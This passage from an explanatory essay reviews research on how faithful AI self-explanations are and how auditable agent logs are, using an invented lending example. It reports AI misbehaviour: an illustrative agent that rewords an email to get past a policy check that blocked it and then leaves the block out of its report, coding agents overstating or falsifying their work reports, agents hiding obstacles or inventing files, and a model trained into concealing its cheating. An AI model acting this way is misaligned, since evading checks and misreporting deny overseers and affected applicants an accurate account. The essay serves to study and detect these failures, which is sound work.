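In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests treat every omission as a false account. Any short text leaves out most of what a model computed, so a text that omits the hint may be incomplete and still describe real reasoning. They took texts that had failed a hint test and replaced each with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%.

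They also generated up to 128 reasoning texts per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 90% for a small Gemma model but below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, generating more texts made little difference. They explain the result for the professor's opinion by saying that the model had room to mention only some of its reasons.

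This fairly corrects the claim that such texts are worthless, but it would not help a refused applicant much. A lender stores one text per decision, not 16. And if an unlawful factor contributed to the refusal, a letter listing only the lawful factors misleads the applicant, even if each of those factors played a part.

### What self-explanations can predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by their usefulness for prediction. They gave 18 models questions drawn mostly from real data, such as whether an employee would soon leave or a patient had heart disease. A second model saw the answer and predicted what the first would say about a similar case, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

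$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, the explanation removes 5 of the 25 points of error, a gain of 20%. Gains across the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on information about itself that outsiders lack.

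In 5 to 15% of cases, though, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening, but chose to swerve when the genders were reversed. On average, gender and race were not the main problem. In the income prediction task, changing a person's education made such misleading explanations about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference.

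These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. If a factor changes only a few decisions in a hundred, an explanation that omits it can still predict most decisions correctly. Such an explanation may be enough for an engineer who wants to know how the model usually behaves, but it is less useful to an applicant whose decision was changed by that factor.

Reasoning text is more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. In a long calculation, for example, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept this and want researchers to judge faithfulness task by task. But a model that needs to write something may not need those particular words. In some experiments, models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler tokens first. Most loan applications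 are probably easy. A model can reach a decision from a few figures on a form, which leaves it free to write almost any justification. A lender could test this by having the model decide a sample of cases without writing reasoning. If the decisions stay the same, the model probably didn't need the text to reach them.

### Checking that the evidence exists

One remedy is to require the model to quote evidence for each judgement and have ordinary software check that the quotation appears in the application. Alsayed (2026) tried this on synthetic job interviews in *When AI Should Not Decide*. A language model judged each answer against three criteria and recommended advancing the candidate, not advancing them, or deferring the decision. In the final test of 216 answers, the software confirmed the quotations for 608 of the 648 judgements. Another 34 needed no quotation, and six failed the check.

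Rejecting unsupported judgements barely improved the results. Disagreements with the reference answers fell from 9 of 200 firm recommendations to 8 of 195. In an earlier round, the number stayed at 26 while the number of firm recommendations fell from 198 to 192. (Language models also helped write the reference answers, so agreement with them does not prove that a recommendation was right.)

The check catches invented evidence, which would be a serious fault in a refusal letter. But as Alsayed notes, a genuine quotation can be irrelevant, ambiguous or too weak to support the conclusion. For example, Claude's two loan texts could both have quoted the debt ratio word for word and passed the check, although they used it to justify opposite decisions.

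Alsayed also required the system to give the same recommendation for three differently worded versions of an answer if they appeared to contain the same evidence. In the final test, this rule made the system defer 11 more recommendations, 10 of which had agreed with the reference. A consistency rule can therefore send many sound decisions to a human reviewer to catch a few doubtful ones.

### Splitting the decision into steps

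A more ambitious remedy is to divide the decision among several components, each passing its output to the next. In the invented loan, a language model could read the debt payments from a bank statement, a calculator could work out the ratio, and revision 18 could set the required score. The log would then contain a value that anyone can check against the statement, followed by two steps that anyone can recalculate.

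*LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025) describes a pipeline for business strategy. In one of its procedures, language models list the factors in a problem and rate how strongly each affects the others, from 0 to 3. Ordinary code adds up the ratings and classifies each factor, for instance as a driver or a buffer. A reader who doubts the result can find the rating responsible, change it and rerun the steps that follow. Over 100 runs on a logistics case, the pipeline found on average 55.5% of the 26 factors that people had identified in a study. It gave these matching factors the same role as the study did 57% of the time.

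The log is meant to document the process, not what happens inside the language model, so it cannot show why the model gave a rating of 3 instead of 1. A lender would have the same difficulty if a language model rated "stability of employment" from 1 to 5 and a rule used the rating. The rule would be open to inspection, but the applicant's religion could still affect the rating. Splitting a decision into steps helps most when the language model only extracts facts and explicit rules make the judgement.

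### Removing what the explanation leaves out

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the decision to fit the explanation. The software prompts the model for a decision and an explanation, deletes from the input every fact that the explanation did not give as a reason, and prompts the model again in a fresh session. If Claude's first explanation had not given religion as a reason, the software would delete the sentence about it, and the second decision could not depend on that sentence.

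The researchers compared this with splitting a question into sub-questions that the model answers separately. The test used 100 questions designed to trigger social stereotypes. The scores below measure how closely a fact's influence on the answer matches how often the model's explanations cite it as a reason, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model | Unchanged | Sub-questions | Removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
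| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, so small differences mean little. For Qwen3.5-27B, removal reduced the number of influential but uncredited facts from 12 to 6, while sub-questions alone did not reduce it. The model generates the sub-questions from the whole input, so an unmentioned fact can still affect them.

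For lending, an advantage of removal is that no one has to guess the problem in advance. Its main weakness is that deleting one fact, such as the applicant's religion, does little if the applicant's name or address suggests the same thing. Models may also credit different facts from one run to the next, and Qwen3.5-9B did this so often that removal introduced about as many uncredited influences as it eliminated. Removal also cannot detect a reason that the explanation cites but the decision did not use. A lender using this method should log both versions of the application so that a reader can tell which one produced the decision.

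### Training models to state their reasons

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the model itself to write more informative reasoning. Their method rewards reasoning that helps a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. For example, the reasoning should cite a professor's opinion as an influence if and only if it changed the answer. The trained model may still defer to professors, since the method rewards disclosing their influence rather than resisting it.

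Training raised the second model's score on planted hints by about 35 points. The score is the square root of the product of two rates, how often the model detects a real influence and how often it correctly finds none. On ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance, prediction improved by only about 2 points. The models apparently learned to report the kind of influence they were trained on much better than their reasons in general.

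The improvement also did not extend to hints that argued against an answer. If the same is true of credit decisions, the training would help least with the facts that counted against refused applicants, which are the facts they most need to know.

Training on the reasoning text can also make it less informative. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed that it was cheating on a task. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating. A lender that penalised every mention of religion could likewise end up with a model that still takes religion into account but never mentions it in the log.

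## Step records for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or email. An agent can carry out a loan decision itself, rather than only writing "approve" or "reject" for the lender to act on, so its log has to cover actions as well as reasons. The software that runs the agent usually keeps an execution trace, which lists each tool call, including what the agent sent and what came back. The agent also writes down its reasoning before each action and a final report to the person who set the task.

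### Three accounts of one email

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records and emails a customer. A policy check blocks the first attempt, the agent tries again with different text, an employee approves the new version, and the email goes out. The next day the recipient complains that it disclosed something it should not have.

Suppose the company is the lender from the loan example, which does not allow credit-file details in emails. Employee 31 asks the agent to explain the refusal to the applicant, and the agent leaves this (invented) trace:

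| Step | Time | Component | Input | Result | Earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Customer database | Agent's query, for employee 31 | Ratio 45%; score 612; 2 late payments | none |
| 2 | 14:02:31 | Policy check, revision 6 | Draft A | Blocked: credit-file details | 1 |
| 3 | 14:02:58 | Policy check, revision 6 | Draft B | Passed; needs approval | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 14:09:40 | Employee 47 | Draft B | Approved | 3 |
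| 5 | 14:09:41 | Email tool | Draft B | Sent | 4 |

Draft A contains the phrase "two late payments". Draft B gives the same information as "you paid two bills after the due date", but the check does not detect that wording.

Before step 3, the agent's reasoning might read, "The check flagged the late payments. I'll reword that part." Its final report might read, "I emailed the applicant to explain the refusal. The message passed the policy check and a colleague approved it." Everything in the report is true, but employee 31 would not learn from it that the check had blocked an earlier draft or that the new one repeated the same details.

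An auditor can find this out from the trace if it includes the text of both drafts. Without step 2, the trace would show no sign of a problem. Nian and colleagues make the same point about their example: without the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a retry that got around the policy. The reasoning text also records that the agent changed the wording because of the block. If the text had not mentioned the block, the block could still have been the reason, since such text often leaves out what influenced the model.

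The link back to step 1 matters too. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that a company may let an agent send messages but forbid it to do so after it has read confidential data in the same session. An auditor who sees only step 5 cannot tell whether that restriction applied.

### Reports that the trace contradicts

Unlike the email report, which misleads by leaving things out, some reports are wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between software developers and their agents. In one case, an agent uploaded a fix for a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". The system had returned a healthy result, but for an older version of the code. Later checks found that the old program was still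 running and the new one had not started. The healthy result already included a version identifier that contradicted the agent's report, but a log that kept only the word "healthy" would have omitted that identifier.

The researchers classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing a lot of real work. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". An evaluator who looked only at the tests would have accepted the report.

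To measure how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues also drew a random sample of 435 work reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). This is probably the best available estimate for ordinary coding work. One false or unsupported statement about a small part of the work was enough for a report to count, so the figure does not mean that over a third of the tasks failed.

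Rates are higher in experiments where the task cannot be completed. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 language models 200 tasks with obstacles that an honest agent would have reported, such as a broken file reader or a missing document.

| Obstacle | What the agent did without telling the user | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file would not open | Answered anyway | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
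| The file lacked the information | Answered anyway | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file would not open, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
| The file did not exist online | Made up a file | 45% | 0% to 70% |

GPT-5 was the model with 0% in the last row. It also often wrote a substitute file, but it labelled it as synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest.

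Part of the problem may be the instructions, many of which demanded a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers dropped that demand, the share of failures that one DeepSeek model left unreported fell from 87.5% to 47.5%. A lender that lets its agent return only "sent" or "not sent" should therefore add a field for problems. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the three models tested this way still concealed problems in 25% to 50% of cases.

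Newer agents still misreport their work, though the rates depend heavily on the test. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked on both development cases, although the final file differed from every version it had run. Another part of that benchmark checks agents' claims against logs and output files. There, 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a working agent contained a contradiction. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) looked only for glaring mismatches, such as claiming that tests had passed without running any. It found them in five of 18 runs for Gemini CLI, two for Claude Code and none for most other configurations.

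Pressure makes false reports more likely. In *DecepEval* (2026), an agent that had not changed the code gave a deceptive report after being warned that an honest one would bring an immediate penalty. Without the warning, it truthfully reported that it had not delivered the work. *AgentDecept* (2026) compared 477 tasks under pressure with matching tasks without pressure and found large differences among nine models. Some agents claimed success after a failure, while others left out limitations they knew about.

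### Correcting a report before the user sees it

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define the mismatch with two yes-or-no judgements: whether the trace supports that the agent completed the task as required, and whether the report claims or strongly implies that it did. A report is unfaithful if it claims completion that the trace does not support. The definition makes no assumption about intent, so such a report is unfaithful whether the agent was confused or deceptive. The definition covers only claims of completion, so the report from the lender's agent, which did send an approved email, might well pass.

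Their dataset contains 3,210 runs, of which 940 (29%) are unfaithful. The researchers took the impossible tasks from Guo and colleagues, added tasks that could succeed, and collected extra runs of whichever kind was scarce to balance the data, so the 29% is not an estimate of how often unfaithful runs occur naturally.

The MCAIR system uses a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at each step and estimates the risk of an unfaithful report. If the risk is above a threshold, the system prompts the agent to check whether its progress is based on evidence it actually obtained. The system does the same before the final report. Across two models and three sets of instructions, the average rate of unfaithful reports fell from 57% to 16%.

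The paper's summary reports this result as a 40.6% reduction, but that figure is the average drop in percentage points. The relative reduction was about 70%. When instructions pressed Qwen3-8B to finish, correction lowered the rate from 80.9% to 19.7%. Replacing the pressure with a request for honesty lowered it to 33.1% without correction and 9.8% with it. These rates exclude incomplete runs, so they do not show whether correction stopped some runs from finishing. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a lender that rents its model normally lacks.

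The alternative is to have another language model compare the report with the trace, but a longer trace may not help. When GPT-4o-mini judged reports by Qwen3-8B, its F1 score fell from 0.697 with the final answer alone to 0.622 with the full trace, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.682 to 0.731. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

The way a checker reads the trace greatly affects how many unfaithful claims it finds. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the trace and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it found 59.71% of them. Their own detector, which uses the same model but checks the evidence for each claim in turn, found 86.98% and raised a smaller share of false alarms.

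### Five conditions for a usable record

A report can be checked against a trace only if the trace is adequate. Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor must be able to state: which action took place, in what context, whether it complied with a policy, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. The trace must meet a separate condition for each of these.

| Condition | What it requires | What a gap could hide in the email case |
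|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Enough detail to reconstruct each relevant action | The text of the drafts |
| Lifecycle coverage | Retries, blocks, approvals and handovers | The blocked attempt |
| Policy checkability | Every field that a policy check needs | Who approved the email |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the action back to whoever started it | That employee 31 asked for it |
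| Evidence integrity | Protection against undetected changes | A later edit to the approval |

They also define measures for these conditions. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for the actions it covers. If the lender logs all five steps but keeps only one of four necessary fields for each, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%. A dashboard that showed only coverage would make the log look much more complete than it is.

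The scale for evidence integrity runs from no protection, through append-only logs and hash chains, to digital signatures. Even digital signatures do not protect the log from a lender that holds the signing key.

### One missing field

The paper's formal result concerns policies that a machine can check, such as "no email without prior approval". A check has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the record cannot settle the question. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that policy $\pi$ requires, and let $\hat F(s)$ be the fields that the log preserves about step $s$. The policy is decidable only if

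$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \hat F(s)$$

where $S_\pi$ contains the steps that could supply evidence. If one required field is missing from all of these steps, the condition fails and the policy is undecidable.

Suppose the lender requires someone other than the requester to approve each email. Checking this requires the employee numbers of both the requester and the approver. If the software logs "approved" without the approver's number, nobody can tell from the log whether the requester approved their own request. Logging more emails in the same way or storing all of the agent's reasoning would not help.

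The proof follows almost directly from the definition, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not deep. It can also be too strict. If the log shows that an email was never sent, nobody broke the approval rule, even if the approver's number is missing. The lender should still write down its policies first and derive the log's fields from them, since it cannot add the approver's number to old entries.

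The result also applies only to policies with a clear structure. Whether a text breaks the rule "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer" depends on what a reader could work out from it, so people may still disagree about whether it does, even when every field in the log is filled in. The ban on credit-file details has the same weakness, which is why draft B got through.

### How practical such records are

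Nian and colleagues support their position with three separate pieces of evidence, all from tools that members of the group developed.

The least direct evidence is a security scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical. The authors argue that a system which passes unchecked input to its tools is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is reasonable, but the scan did not measure how complete the projects' records were. The count may also include many false alarms. When a later version of the tool scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting set aside 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

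The evidence on speed is better. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's policies, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds extra. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay would be hard to notice. (Waiting for a human takes far longer, of course. Employee 47 needed almost seven minutes.)

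Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its record shows which agent made a call, but only part of the chain of requests behind it. If an employee asked a planning agent to do a job and it passed the job to an email agent, the log might not trace the request back past the email agent.

The third experiment tests what an auditor can recover when the log is gone. Each agent's software slightly biases its choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the keys can later search a text for these patterns and estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution accuracy was only 21.51% to 24.45%, while the comparison methods reached 0% to 4.17%.

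This could help if two agents wrote the lender's email together and somebody lost the trace. It would not show that an earlier draft existed or that anyone approved the final one. The company must also have set up the keys before the agents wrote anything, and a company that careful could have kept a proper log.

None of the three experiments is an audit. Nobody has yet measured all five conditions in a single running system with known violations and shown that an auditor reaches the right verdict.

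### Brain API and the options not taken

An execution trace normally lists what the agent did. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a record that also lists what the system could have done instead. In this design, a separate software layer receives a goal, lists the tools that could achieve it, removes those that a policy forbids, ranks the rest and chooses one. The record, called a decision artifact, stores the choice along with each rejected candidate and the reason.

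In Chernov's example, a user wants a regulatory summary of a dataset. The record lists the summarising tool the system chose and two it rejected, one because it was not trusted enough for the data and the other because it would have processed the data in a region where the data is not allowed to go. The user can see from the record why the system did not choose the cheaper cloud service.

Chernov compared this record with an admission log, the kind kept by a checker that accepts or rejects a single proposal. The test used ten decisions under published policies for Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run their software.

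| Auditor's question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which tool served it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

The score of six to two means less than it appears to. Chernov chose the questions, and an admission checker never receives a list of alternatives, so its log could hardly include them. The two records seem to document different kinds of decision.

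Chernov took the highest-ranked candidate recorded as passing the policies, and this matched the actual choice in all ten cases. The match shows that the record is consistent with itself. But if the software had wrongly recorded that a permitted tool broke a policy, the same calculation would reproduce the mistake. To catch it, an auditor would need the policy and the original input, as with revision 18 of the lending rule.

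An early version of the prototype made such mistakes, disagreeing with the published verdicts in 5 of 42 cases because it could not represent exemptions. A record of those decisions would have accurately described what the program did, but the reason it gave would have been wrong under the real policy. After the repair, the prototype agreed with all 42 verdicts, though it could express only 28 of the 49 policies in the collection.

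The experiments did not test how the software finds options, ranks several acceptable ones or turns the choice into a plan, and they did not measure its speed under load. Each of the ten decisions had one permitted and one forbidden option, so ranking hardly mattered. The prototype also omits parts of its own format. It stores nothing about the circumstances at the time of the decision, and it keeps only an identifier for the user's goal.

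### TRACE and the claims behind an action

Suppose the lender's email also tells the applicant, "If you lower your debt payments to 1,200, we will approve the loan." The trace would contain this sentence, and a Brain API record might show why the agent chose email over a phone call, but neither would show the basis for the promise.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record for claims of this kind. Each entry lists the agent's claim, its type, the evidence offered, the tests it passed or failed, what is missing, and the resulting verdict. The type of claim sets the standard of proof. "Applicants with lower debt ratios are approved more often" describes a pattern, which past decisions can support. The promise to the applicant predicts the effect of a change, so it needs evidence of how restructuring a debt affects the score.

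The format requires "no durable state change without a record", so an agent may not store a memory or proceed with a plan until there is an entry with a verdict. In Chang and Chang's example, a system plans a rescue route through a flood. Its prediction model gives the plan a high confidence score, but other scores show that the situation is unlike the data the model learned from. The system therefore records the plan as on hold and requests a drone observation. Based on the new evidence, it adds a revised claim without deleting the old one, then clears a different route.

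This example is an illustration, not an experiment. Chang and Chang specify a benchmark but leave testing a complete system to future work, so there is no evidence yet that TRACE records lead to better decisions or help auditors. The scores measure how well an entry complies with TRACE's own policy, and Chang and Chang do not present them as an objective measure of reasoning quality.

If a language model writes the claim, selects the evidence and issues the verdict, the entry is still only a stated reason, though better organised. The structure would make some gaps easier to spot, such as an empty evidence field next to the promise about 1,200, which should worry employee 47. But a model that writes plausible reasoning in paragraphs can presumably write it in fields too, so a lender would want ordinary software to fill in whatever it can, such as the result of rerunning the lending rule.

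### What a recorder can observe

Recommendations from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 cover more than the usual trace. Under them, developers would log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, which the surrounding software can capture. They would also log the agent's reasoning, including how it divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. An investigator would most want to know this reasoning, but software can observe only part of it.

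| Item | What software can observe | What only the model can state |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the goal | A written task list; jobs passed to other agents | Why it divided the work this way |
| Rejected plans | Draft A; tools that a policy filter removed | An idea it dropped before acting, such as phoning the applicant |
| Influence of retrieved information | That the late payments were in the model's input when it wrote draft B | That they were its reason for a particular sentence |

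Records of rejected plans therefore provide two very different grades of evidence. In Brain API, ordinary software holds the list of candidates and removes the forbidden ones, so the record describes what happened. If an agent writes "I considered phoning but decided against it", the log proves only that the agent wrote the sentence. A single field for rejected alternatives would not distinguish the two. The developer should at least mark each entry as observed or stated.

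For retrieved information, the trace has the same limit as the loan graphs of Huynh and colleagues. The link from step 1 to draft B shows that the model received the information about late payments, but doesn't show whether it affected the text. Hao and colleagues found that asking the model afterwards is unreliable.

The lender could still test for influence, however, by deleting the late payments from the stored input, having the model write draft B again many times, and comparing the results with drafts written from the full input. If overdue bills disappear from the new drafts, the database entry was very likely the source. The test requires the complete input at that step, the exact version of the model, and a simulated email tool so that nothing reaches the applicant. It doesn't work for an idea that the agent rejected and never acted on, because there is no output to compare.
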